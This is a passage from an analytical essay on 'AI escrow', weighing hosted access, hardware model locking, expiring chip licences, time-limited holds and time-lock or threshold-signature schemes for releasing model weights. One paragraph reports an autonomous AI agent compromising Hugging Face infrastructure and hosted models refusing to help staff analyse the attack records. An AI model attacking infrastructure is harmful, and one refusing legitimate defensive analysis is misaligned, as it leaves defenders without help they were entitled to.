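Hosted access also lets the host stop only part of the service. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a provider that checks its customers' identities can grant virologists access to sensitive functions and revoke it from anyone who misuses them. A host could likewise refuse questions about pathogens and still answer questions about crops. If a mistaken stop withholds only a tenth of the benefit, and the narrow refusal still prevents the harm, then at L = 500 false stops lose at most 9 of benefit against 40 of prevented harm, so the override is worth having whatever its error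 rate. The host can also restore the service the next day if it was wrong. However, the host sees what the beneficiary asks, and a government may not want a rival to see its questions.

Sealing the weights inside hardware would avoid that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called model locking as part of a proposed global system for pausing dangerous training. The chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. Developers could train and test the model, but nobody could use the weights outside approved environments until an oversight body granted a key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the scheme could require several parties to grant the key together.

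Al Ramiah and colleagues designed model locking to control the moment of release, and they acknowledge that it would not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally. The depositor in an escrow could therefore keep using a model that the key-holders had judged too dangerous for the beneficiaries. Whether the key-holders can end access after release depends on what the key does. If it decrypts the weights into an ordinary file, the beneficiary keeps them, and the lock can only be used to stop the handover. If it lets particular chips read the weights internally for a month at a time, the key-holders can still end access later. This second arrangement needs much better hardware security, because the beneficiary would have the chips in its own building and years to attack them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years of research for model locking, and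 the chips would also have to change. Parties who signed in 2027 might have the technology by 2032, but they would be relying on hardware that did not exist when they signed.

Licensed chips are closer to working. In the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, each licence gives a chip a fixed budget of computation, and the chip shuts down or slows severely once it has used the budget. The owner can load the next licence from physical media, so the chip needs no internet connection. An owner who expects to be refused the next licence can delay the effect by running the chip slowly, so a licence that covers thirty days at full speed lasts three hundred days at a tenth of that speed. A licence with an expiry date prevents this, but the chip then needs a clock that the owner cannot reset.

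Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that chip licensing in firmware, the low-level software of the chip, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low and warn of forged licences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips should need regular cryptographic signatures to keep running. This is meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though they say such measures cannot give perfect security. Each disabled chip helps against smugglers, but a government that already has the weights needs few chips to run a model. Commey reports that the developer of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. A beneficiary with plain weights and 64 unlicensed chips could therefore run the model even if it were refused a licence. Licences alone can limit how widely a beneficiary uses a model,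 but withdrawing the model also requires sealed weights.

Legal terms do even less to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, and that people allegedly used those models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Some proposals avoid the technical problem by never promising outsiders the weights. Under the Forethought plan, outsiders would have restricted access to only the models that the project chose to offer. Releasing any weights would be a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding states. The same majorities would decide whether an outside state was still in good standing, and a state that was not would lose its access and all AI-related trade. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block such a decision but could not make it alone. An outsider would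 therefore have some protection in a dispute with the United States, but none in a dispute with the founders as a group.

### The objection from dependence

A beneficiary that gave up training its own models in return for hosted access would depend on the host for as long as it used the model. Commey lists risks including surveillance, discriminatory refusals, censorship, political capture of the provider and sudden withdrawal. According to Commey, a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires American agencies to prevent vendors or adversaries from unilaterally disabling or materially modifying the systems they use for their missions. A beneficiary could reasonably ask why it should accept terms that the United States, the likeliest depositor, rejects for its own government.

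Access can also fail without anyone deciding to end it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When its staff tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished analysing the more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. The company recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that users keep a tested model of their own in reserve.

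Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much dependence on a provider can matter. It compares hosted access with an early copy for selected defenders followed by publication, with publication under default safeguards, and with publication under few restrictions. Hosted access came out best in 18.3 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share was 25.8 percent where the one-off cost of relying on a provider was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 12.7 percent where it was in the highest quarter. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. The alternatives also involve publication, which is riskier than a handover to named governments. Hosted access did best where misuse would be severe and adversaries would be slow to find substitutes, which are the only conditions under which an AI escrow would make sense.

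One reply is to use several hosts in different countries, so that the beneficiary loses the model only if all of them refuse. This protects the beneficiary well against a single hostile government, but it weakens the power to stop a dangerous model. Suppose there are three hosts who judge independently, each with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. All three would wrongly refuse a safe model only once in a thousand times, but they would all refuse a dangerous one only 51 percent of the time. At L = 2,000, the value of the arrangement falls from +41 to about −8. At L = 500, it falls only from 71 to about 66. Hosts that shared their evidence would probably stop dangerous models more often, but they would also wrongly refuse safe ones together more often. Using several hosts is therefore reasonable when a model's worst plausible harm is moderate, but it is a poor choice for a model that might help cause a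 pandemic.

A host could also offer service guarantees. It could promise notice before ending service for ordinary uses, while reserving the right to refuse a short list of dangerous uses immediately. It could post collateral, as in Patell and Guest's version of escrow, and forfeit it if it cut off the beneficiary for any other reason, though someone would have to judge the reason, and the power shift problem would weaken the penalty. For people who defend critical infrastructure, Commey suggests that providers set up an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one incident, with isolated workspaces and tamper-evident logs. Alternatively, responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. Applied to escrow, this would give the beneficiary unencrypted weights for an older, safer model and hosted access to the best one. If the host withdrew access, the beneficiary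 would lose only the best model's advantage over the older one, so threatening to withdraw would give the host less leverage.

The remaining reply is that the dependence can run both ways. The founding states in Forethought's proposed project include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the United States needs them to make advanced chips. They could threaten to withhold chips or the lithography machines that print them, or to close their markets to American AI products. Forethought lists these threats as ways to bring the United States into the project, but they could also protect a state's access afterwards. But they work slowly. A host can cut off access in minutes, whereas a refusal to sell it more machines would leave it with all the chips it already had. Most states that would want an escrow also make nothing the leader cannot buy elsewhere. They can threaten to start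 training again, but that threat weakens with each year they hold back, unless the agreement lets them keep the chips and trained staff they would need.

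## The case for a power to stop that is limited and expires

An agreement can do more than grant or withhold an override, the two options considered so far. It can also specify which dangers justify a stop, how much the objector must prove, how long the stop lasts and what it costs. The middle view holds that such terms can prevent most abuse and still stop most dangerous releases. The usual instrument is a *hold*, an override that expires after a set time unless somebody renews it.

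A hold makes the holder's mistakes cheaper for the beneficiary. In the earlier figures, a false stop cost the beneficiary the whole value of a safe release, which was 100. If the model loses 15 percent of its value a year, a mistaken hold of 90 days costs about 4, and one of 180 days about 8. A beneficiary that is sure of getting the model in the end can therefore accept long delays. With a 0.1 chance that the model is dangerous and worth nothing, joining stays worthwhile up to these total delays:

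| Cost of joining | Model loses 15 percent a year | Model loses 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Almost 5 years | 14 months |
| 60 | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 80 | Almost 9 months | 2 months |

Near competitors lose the most by joining and can tolerate the least delay. If models lost half their value every year, a competitor that expected even one 90-day hold would refuse to sign.

### Four ways to limit a power to stop

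A seller who ships goods abroad often wants a bank's promise to pay as well as the buyer's. Under a letter of credit, the bank pays once the seller presents the right documents, even if the buyer complains about the goods. Lawyers call this the independence principle. FindLaw's *Letter of Credit Litigation* describes an exception in American law for fraud. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), the exception covers even documents that appear to be in order. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 25 5 109* lets a court block payment only if it finds that the law does not otherwise forbid the order, that anyone the order could hurt is adequately protected against loss, that the applicant (here, the buyer) meets the state's usual conditions for such relief, and that the applicant is "more likely than not" to prove its claim. The power is narrow, but FindLaw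 reports that applicants have increasingly won such orders, often in proceedings that did not include the party waiting for the money.

Software escrow protects a customer whose supplier might go bankrupt. The developer deposits its source code, the human-readable form of the program, with an agent. Under a common form of contract, the customer notifies the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the agent passes the notice to the developer. The developer then has a short period, often ten business days, to object. If it stays silent, the agent hands over the code. If it objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides. A single objection can therefore delay the release for as long as the dispute lasts.

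After the attacks of September 2001, American constitutional lawyers debated how to give a government emergency powers without making them permanent. One proposal, the supermajoritarian escalator, would let the executive act alone for a week or two while the legislature convened. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. Keeping them longer would take 60 percent of the votes for the next two months, 70 percent for the two after that, and 80 percent from then on, so an ever smaller minority could end the emergency. A government that expected to need those votes would have a reason to use its powers carefully. The escalator suits a power that does harm while it lasts, such as detention without trial, and that a government can claim again after another attack. A release of model weights can't be undone, so the designers of an escrow need to be more careful about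 what happens when a renewal vote fails.

Trade agreements usually contain escape clauses, which let a state suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why using these clauses must carry a penalty. In their model, two identical countries bargain over the penalty, then trade repeatedly while domestic pressure for protection rises and falls unpredictably. If the penalty is too low, both countries use the clause all the time and cooperate little. If it is too high, a country under severe pressure abandons the agreement. A moderate penalty makes cooperation more durable than it would be with no escape clause. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) imposed such a penalty by requiring a state that used the clause to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt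 or face equivalent retaliation.

Their result needs adjusting to fit an escrow. The countries in the model meet again in every period, so one that has paid the penalty can return to cooperating, and each tolerates the other's escapes because it may need one itself. An escrow has a single handover, and mostly the depositor will want to escape it. Nobody could enforce a penalty in 2032 by threatening to stop cooperating in 2033, so the depositor would have to post the penalty in advance.

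| Arrangement | Who decides | If nobody acts | What an objection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | A court | The bank pays | Proof of probable fraud, and protection for the other side |
| Software escrow | An arbitrator or court | The agent releases the code | Often just a written notice |
| Emergency powers | The legislature | The powers lapse | A growing share of the votes |
| Trade escape clause | The state seeking relief, under agreed conditions | The concession continues | Compensation or equal retaliation |

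### Grounds and proof

Arms control treaties set a loose standard for leaving. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which Finke surveys, allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events" that "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the withdrawing state, and let that state judge its own interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under similar wording in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. In an escrow, such wording would let the depositor stop a release whenever it disliked losing its lead. A narrower clause would list dangers to people in general, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals and power grids, and would exclude the depositor's competitive position. It would also require evidence that did not exist at signing. The depositor could lodge its own test results with the model in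 2027, so reviewers could later tell a new discovery from an old one.

If some grounds for a hold cost less to use than others, depositors have a reason to mislabel their case. Rosendorff and Milner cite research that calls anti-dumping laws "a poor man's" escape clause, because a state that accuses an exporter of unfair pricing avoids the compensation that the real escape clause requires. Similarly, if an escrow charged for a hold over pathogens but not for one over stolen weights, some depositors would claim theft when their real concern was pathogens. Charging the same for every ground removes that incentive.

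How much the objector should have to prove depends on the harm at stake. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Refusing the release for good is worthwhile when q·L > (1 − q)·B, with L and B as before the harm of a dangerous release and the benefit of a safe one. This is the same as

q > B / (B + L)

With B = 100, the threshold is 50 percent if L is also 100, about 17 percent if L is 500, and under 5 percent if L is 2,000. The commercial standard of "more likely than not" is right when a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal do about equal damage, as they roughly do when the stake is money. For a model that might help cause a pandemic, that standard would mean releasing it even with a 40 percent chance that it was dangerous.

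But a depositor could probably show a 5 percent chance of something terrible in any very capable model. An agreement can manage this by requiring little evidence to start a hold and more at each renewal. A 90-day hold that would settle the question causes a loss of only about 4, so at L = 2,000 even a 0.2 percent chance of danger justifies it. Three months of testing should give an objector better evidence if the danger is real, but probably won't if the objection is a pretext.

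Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, instead puts the burden on those who want to proceed. In her plan for an AI project directly controlled by the American government, developers would have to make an affirmative case for safety at formal checkpoints before starting the next stage. That works when whoever wants to proceed also has the model. In an escrow, the beneficiary wants to proceed but doesn't have the model, while the depositor could make the safety case but has little reason to make it well. Her reporting requirement would suit an escrow better. Staff would report worrying capabilities at regular intervals, and also well before these reached the level that stops development. If an escrow required such reports from 2027 onward, beneficiaries could see a danger build up, and they could reasonably distrust an alarm in the last month if earlier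 reports had shown no sign of the danger.

### Length, review and cost

The length of a hold should depend on how fast reviewers can learn. In the experiment Finke describes, members of the public found in five days what paid testers had missed, so reviewers may learn more from a few weeks with many testers than from a year with few. The upper limit comes from the table of tolerable delays and is a matter of months for near competitors.

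The party that stops a release should not also judge whether the stop was justified. The Roman Republic applied this principle in emergencies. A consul could appoint a dictator but could not appoint himself, and the dictator's term ended after six months. Reviewers also need access to the escrowed model, which a depositor that stops the release would otherwise deny them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports on AI chips with built-in rules, describes tests inside secure hardware that reveal only the final result, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Engineers have already built a prototype with existing secure hardware. Reviewers could test the locked copy this way, using questions from both sides. Since that copy dates from 2027, the depositor could not have altered it afterwards to make it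 look more dangerous.

Charging the depositor for a hold discourages false alarms, but the charge is easy to set wrong. Suppose 90 more days of lead are worth 10 to the depositor, and a dangerous release would cause it 500 in harm. If a hold costs 5, the depositor gains by objecting every time, with or without evidence. If it costs 15, the depositor gains only when it sees more than a 1 percent chance of danger. At a cost of 100, that threshold rises to 18 percent, so a purely self-interested depositor would let through a model with a one-in-six chance of being dangerous.

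The price should also rise as the release date approaches, because the beneficiaries have given up more by then. A fixed sum would suffer from Patell and Guest's power shift problem, since it may be trifling to a state that AI has made rich. Instead of money, the depositor could provide computing capacity, or suspend its own use of the model for as long as the hold lasts. Suspension is a good test of sincerity, because a depositor using a pretext would lose the advantage it was trying to protect. But suspension is too harsh where the only danger is that more parties would have copies, and others would have to verify that the depositor had switched the model off.

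### Who has to act when the time runs out

The most important term is the one that sets what happens if the reviewers don't reach a decision. Suppose five reviewers have to decide by 1 January 2032, and a decision requires three votes. Two want to stop the release, one wants to allow it, and two are undecided. If the agreement requires three votes to stop the release, the custodian hands over the model, but if it requires three votes to allow the release, the model stays locked, even though the reviewers believe and do the same things in both cases.

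If the model is released when reviewers make no decision, the objector has to gather evidence, file it in time, pay the costs and persuade the reviewers. If the model is withheld when they make no decision, the beneficiary has to do all this without having the model, and every reviewer who is absent, afraid or undecided counts against it. The depositor could then block release without objecting, by keeping the reviewers from reaching a decision, perhaps by delaying an appointment. Letters of credit and software escrow both favour delivery for this reason. A default can also work against the party that benefits from the status quo, as in the mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

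The potential harm can still be great enough to justify holding by default. If the reviewers are deadlocked and the chance of danger is still 0.1, releasing is worth 90 − 0.1L and not releasing is worth 0. On those figures alone, a deadlock should lead to release when L is below 900 and to a hold when it is above. Releasing by default also protects the restraint that the promise secured, which raises that threshold. A workable compromise is to release by default but let a properly filed objection stop the release automatically for a few days, after which the hold ends unless the reviewers act to continue it.

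The technical setup may determine what happens when no one acts, whatever the contract says. If several key-holders must combine their parts of a key, the model stays locked when they do nothing, even if their agreement tells them to release it. A custodian with a complete copy can either release or withhold the model by default. Chips already in the beneficiary's hands have to stop by default. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block any signal to stop. The only reliable remote switch is therefore a permission that expires unless renewed.

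### Chip rules that expire

The most detailed scheme of this kind is Aarne and Petrie's, in the third report of the series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The scheme governs updates to the rules that a chip's built-in processor enforces, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

A chip would accept new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers had signed them. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would build the public keys for checking their signatures into each chip. Since all must sign, no approver can impose rules on the others. But a new restriction has to wait until even the approver least worried about the danger agrees, and adding approvers slows every change. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

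Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, for example three months, measured by a clock on the chip. The chip would then lock down unless the owner had installed the current rules, so owners could not keep old rules that suited them better. The first versions might last only a month so that approvers could repair faults quickly. As Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an owner can ignore an update for as long as the current permission lasts, but very frequent renewals burden operators.

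If the rules expired and could not be extended, all the chips would stop whenever negotiations over the next rules failed, so any approver could demand concessions for its signature. An approver that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everybody else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current rules without changing them.

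This opens other loopholes. If an extension needs only a few signatures, some approvers could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. If it needs more, a smaller group can block it. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could refuse to extend until the third met their demands. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions unnoticed. The details of such a device still need research.

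An expired chip could fall back on a restrictive baseline that nobody can revoke, instead of locking down. The baseline would allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, and particular uses that the approvers had signed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it limits what an approver can do to others by refusing to sign. Its permanence is also a risk, since nobody could reliably force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline, and a model signed as safe might turn out to be dangerous much later. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

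The last variant is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. It needs almost no extra mechanism, because if chips never force an update, owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. A ratchet has to start from very strict rules, since nobody can add a restriction later. Nobody could make an owner fix a security flaw that benefits the owner, either.

### An escrowed release of computing capacity

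Aarne and Petrie write about rules for chips, not escrow, so this application of their scheme is an inference. Suppose the leading state promises computing capacity instead of a model. In 2027 it ships chips to the beneficiaries with rules that allow only small training runs. The limit is to rise each January and disappear in 2032. The beneficiaries already have the hardware in their own buildings, and only permission to use it fully is still in escrow.

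If every rise in capacity requires a new set of rules, every approver has to sign it, and the depositor would surely insist on being an approver. The depositor could then block the January 2030 rise by doing nothing. A majority could extend the 2029 rules, which would let the beneficiaries keep the capacity they already had but give them no way to obtain the rest. The rule that protects chip owners from losing capacity does not help owners who are still waiting for it.

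The parties could instead write the whole schedule into the original rules as a ratchet, with the chip's clock raising the limit each January. This would be a self-executing release, which happens when its condition is met without any further decision, so no approver could block it. But suppose that in 2029 engineers find that owners can evade the limit by splitting one large model into several smaller parts. The approvers could publish a repair, but owners exploiting the flaw would decline to install it. Better algorithms would also weaken the scheduled limits, because a training run of a given size would produce a more capable model in 2031 than in 2027.

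One compromise would keep the schedule in the original rules but also require, for each rise in the limit, a fresh certificate that no hold is in force. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update need different numbers of signatures, so a certificate might need a few and a rule change all of them. A chip without a certificate would stay at its current limit for, say, 180 days, after which its clock would raise the limit anyway. A hold would then delay increases without taking away anything the beneficiaries already used, and it would expire on schedule. The flaw would remain, because no approver could overrule the clock, making it one more rule that nobody could force a correction to.

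### Finke's timetable

A hold is part of a longer agreement, which needs its own dates. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI development last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' approval. He gives the parties the final say because he expects them to disagree about how dangerous AI is, and because an organisation deciding alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension needs their agreement, so the limits expire if they do nothing.

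Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the signatories and begins building a data centre to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the work began could respond before it finished. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because withdrawals from earlier treaties caused so much dispute.

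In the running example, the right to withdraw on four months' notice would mostly protect the beneficiaries from an early hold. If the depositor objected in 2029, a beneficiary that doubted it would ever get the model could be free to train by the autumn, having lost about two years instead of five. The depositor would know this when it decided whether to object. The right gives no such protection in December 2031, because the restraint is nearly over by then, which is another reason to charge more for a late objection. The depositor might also agree to extend the restraint by two years and claim that the release should move to 2034 as well, so the agreement should specify in 2027 whether the two dates move together.

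### One hold, day by day

Suppose the parties adopted these terms. Each side names two reviewers, and the four choose a fifth. A hold lasts at most 90 days, and all holds together last at most 180 days. If the reviewers make no decision, the release goes ahead.

- **Day 0, 20 December 2031.** The depositor reports that the model gives beginners working instructions for making a known virus more contagious. It names the ground, files its test records and posts a bond worth 15. The custodian checks only that the file is complete, and stops the release for seven days.
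- **Days 1 to 6.** The reviewers test the locked copy inside sealed machines. The beneficiaries submit questions of their own, which the depositor does not see.
- **Day 7, 27 December.** Three reviewers must find at least a one-in-twenty chance that the report is true. If they do not, or if they fail to vote, the custodian delivers on 1 January and the beneficiaries keep the bond. Three do, so the hold continues to day 90.
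- **Day 8, 28 December.** The depositor opens hosted access to the model for the beneficiaries, with questions about dangerous biology switched off. It has to accept the same restriction on its own use.
- **Day 12, 1 January 2032.** The release date passes. Nobody is in breach, because the agreement provides for the hold.
- **Day 30, 19 January.** The reviewers send their findings to both sides. They could reproduce the result, but only after some retraining.
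- **Day 45, 3 February.** The beneficiaries reply that published papers already contain most of the instructions.
- **Day 60, 18 February.** The depositor offers a version trained without the relevant data. Acceptance would end the procedure, but the beneficiaries think the substitute is much weaker and refuse.
- **Day 90, 19 March.** Renewal now takes four votes and at least a one-in-five chance of danger. If it fails, the custodian delivers the model 78 days late. The delay has cost the beneficiaries a little over 3 of the original 100, and they receive the bond of 15. Here four reviewers agree, and the last hold begins.
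- **Day 180, 17 June.** The reviewers vote for the last time.

The depositor could start this procedure alone, but could not continue it for more than a week without convincing at least one reviewer it had not chosen. Doing nothing would not have helped the depositor at any stage.

### If the danger outlasts the hold

The model may be as dangerous on day 180 as it was when the hold began. If the custodian then has to deliver it, the hold has delayed release by six months without preventing any harm, unless people used the time to prepare. Six months may be enough to repair software that the model could attack, but it is unlikely to be enough to develop a new vaccine and get it to everyone. If the agreement instead allows repeated renewals, the six-month limit has no effect. People will keep finding new evidence that a very capable model is dangerous, so a depositor could start a new hold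 each time the old one ran out.

The hold should end in a decision. If the reviewers find in the last vote that the danger is serious enough, the custodian never delivers the full model, and the depositor owes the beneficiaries something else, such as the safer version and computing capacity. Otherwise, the custodian delivers the full model. The depositor's power still expires, and only the reviewers can make the refusal permanent.

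Some dangerous models would still get out because reviewers would not recognise them in time. At L = 2,000, the standing override in the earlier example caught 80 percent of dangers, stopped 10 percent of safe releases and was worth 41. Suppose a temporary hold is easier to use, so it initially catches 90 percent of dangerous models and delays 30 percent of safe ones. The delays reduce its value by only about 2 in total, even if each lasts the full 180 days. But if, before the hold expires, reviewers confirm only three-quarters of the dangers it catches, about a third of all dangerous models are released anyway, and the hold is worth about 23. It would match the standing override only if reviewers confirmed about 85 percent, and nobody knows whether they could.

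A beneficiary might still prefer the hold, because it would lose far less to mistakes and would no longer depend on the depositor's judgement alone. For the same reason, near competitors might sign an agreement with a hold when they would refuse one with a standing override. If the restraint secured by that agreement were worth at least 18, it would make up the difference. When L is much larger, the reviewers' misses matter more than anything else in the calculation, and letting silence release the model becomes hard to justify.

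Compensation can make up for a poorer state's loss, but it does much less for a rival that wanted the model to avoid falling behind militarily. If the reviewers permanently refuse the release, such a rival would need the depositor to give up the dangerous capability as well, under the kind of verification that the flexHEG reports propose.

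## Can a release be made unstoppable?

The parties can agree that nobody may stop the release, but a key still has to reach the beneficiaries in January 2032. If a custodian keeps the key until then, the custodian can lose it, sell it or refuse to hand it over, and a government can seize it or order the custodian to withhold it. The case for an unstoppable release assumes that the parties can avoid these risks. Cryptographers have worked on the problem since the 1990s and have two main solutions. The key can be the result of a very long calculation, or it can be a signature that a group of computers will publish on the agreed date.

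### A calculation that nobody can hurry

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it before a set time. One intended use was a form of escrow in which a government could get the keys to private messages only after a delay of, say, a year.

The obvious method is to encrypt the message with a short key and let people find it by trying every possibility. This fails because a thousand computers would find the key about a thousand times faster than one. The puzzle therefore needs a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the step before. Rivest and his co-authors chose repeated squaring. The solver takes a number a, squares it, divides by a very large number N, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on for t steps. The result is

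b = a^(2^t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The maker adds the secret key K to b and publishes only the total:

C = K + b mod N

Anyone who has done all t squarings knows b, and can subtract it from C to get K.

The maker can't spend five years preparing a five-year puzzle, so it needs a shortcut. It builds N by multiplying two large secret primes, u and v, and works out φ(N) = (u − 1)(v − 1). It can then find b almost at once:

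e = 2^t mod φ(N)
b = a^e mod N

For a small example, take u = 7, v = 11, a = 2 and t = 10. Then N is 77 and φ(N) is 60. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The shortcut gives e = 2¹⁰ mod 60 = 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. For a large N, nobody else can use the shortcut without finding the primes, which today's computers can't do. The maker destroys the primes once the puzzle is ready.

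In the running example, the depositor would encrypt the weights with K in 2027 and give the beneficiaries the encrypted file and the puzzle. The beneficiaries would run a computer on the puzzle and have the model five years later. There is no custodian, and a depositor that changed its mind in 2029 would have nothing to switch off. Even a raid on the beneficiaries' computer would not end the release if they had backed up the latest remainder, a single number of several hundred digits, because another machine could continue from it.

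Time-lock puzzles give poor control over the release date. A solver who starts a ten-year puzzle five years late finishes about five years late. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might work best for delays of less than a month, and they preferred trusted agents when the timing had to be exact.

### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted the puzzle to take about 35 years to solve. He explained how he chose its length in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. At that speed, the roughly 80 trillion squarings he required would have taken more than 800 years. But he expected computers to become 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent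 faster each year after that.

That forecast implies about 66,000 squarings a second by 2019. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, did about 780,000 a second on a processor found in ordinary PCs. He finished on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing, according to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. A collaboration called Cryptophage used a programmable chip and a new squaring algorithm, and finished on 10 May after two months, or about 15 million squarings a second. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that nobody had found a way round the 80 trillion squarings, but that each one now took far fewer resources than he had predicted.

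An escrow would have less room for such mistakes than a time capsule. A puzzle designed to take five years on Fabrot's ordinary processor would have taken about three months on Cryptophage's machine. If it were designed to take five years on Cryptophage's machine, Fabrot's processor would need almost a century. So the beneficiaries would need the fastest squaring hardware in existence, and everyone involved would have to guess how much faster such hardware could become. If somebody built a much better chip in 2028, the depositor couldn't lengthen a puzzle that the beneficiaries already had.

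Rivest's replacement puzzle shows how wide the allowance has to be. It requires 2^56 squarings with a larger N, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). That would take about 150 years at Cryptophage's speed, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says only that it should last at least 15. A tenfold allowance is reasonable for a time-capsule ceremony, but states that had agreed to hold back until January 2032 could hardly accept one.

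### A group whose future signature is the key

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's other proposal was to have several agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. Anyone could lock a key to the secrets due at a chosen time, so that any k of them would open it. The agents would not have to store anything for the users, and would publish the same secrets whatever people had locked with them.

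A network called drand now does something similar. The League of Entropy, the group of organisations that runs it, set it up to give the public random numbers that nobody can rig. Every few seconds their computers jointly sign the number of the current round and publish the signature. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) showed in *tlock* that these signatures can serve as decryption keys. Since the rounds follow a fixed timetable, a depositor in 2027 can work out which round will fall at midnight on 1 January 2032 and encrypt K so that only the signature for that round will open it.

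The members share a secret number s, and no member ever holds the whole of it. Their public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a set of points that people can add and multiply by whole numbers but can't in practice divide. A public formula turns the round number r into another point, H(r), and the signature for that round is σ = sH(r). The scheme also needs a *pairing*, a function e that combines two points so that e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy). To lock K, the depositor picks a random number w, publishes wG, and scrambles K with the value e(H(r), P)^w. When the signature appears, anyone can compute the same value and unscramble K:

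e(σ, wG) = e(H(r), G)^(sw) = e(H(r), P)^w

The depositor uses w to get this result, and everyone else uses σ. The working scheme also checks that nobody has altered the encrypted message.

Suppose n computers take part and any k can sign. Then k of them can secretly work together to open a deposit early, and n − k + 1 can block it by refusing, since that leaves one too few. In October 2023, according to Romailler (2023), in *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, drand's newest network had 22 computers and needed 12. So any 12 could have opened a deposit early and any 11 could have blocked it. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, here 23, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier:

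| Needed to sign, out of 22 | Can open early | Can block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 18 | 18 | 5 |

Parties that mainly wanted an unstoppable release would choose a low k, and would then have to trust almost every member not to sell the model in 2028.

Counting computers also overstates the protection. drand's *Timelock Encryption* says that 18 organisations ran the first 22 computers, so some ran more than one. Depending on who had the extras, as few as eight organisations could have opened a deposit and as few as seven could have blocked its opening. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes a League of 15 organisations. Members can replace their shares of s when somebody joins or leaves, but s stays the same, so enough old shares from the same period, including those kept by former members, would still reveal it. Leaking s is worse than releasing one signature early,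 because whoever has s can open everything that anyone ever locked with the network, and the victims may not notice.

Blocking a particular deposit is harder than it looks from these numbers, because the members don't know what people have locked. They publish one signature per round, and it opens every deposit tied to that round. To stop one release, they would have to learn its round and publicly withhold that round's signature. The depositor can make this harder by also locking the key to a round on each of the following days, which would force the members to keep skipping rounds. A government could order the members in its own country to withhold signatures, but it would need the cooperation of several other governments to reach 11 of the 22 members.

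### How the network has behaved

The computers have been dependable. Romailler says that by October 2023 they had produced a signature every 30 seconds for three years without missing one. Drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024) reports that some test networks stopped for a total of about 45 minutes during a change of members, but that the main network had 100 percent uptime. Decisions by the people in charge have been a bigger threat to long-dated deposits.

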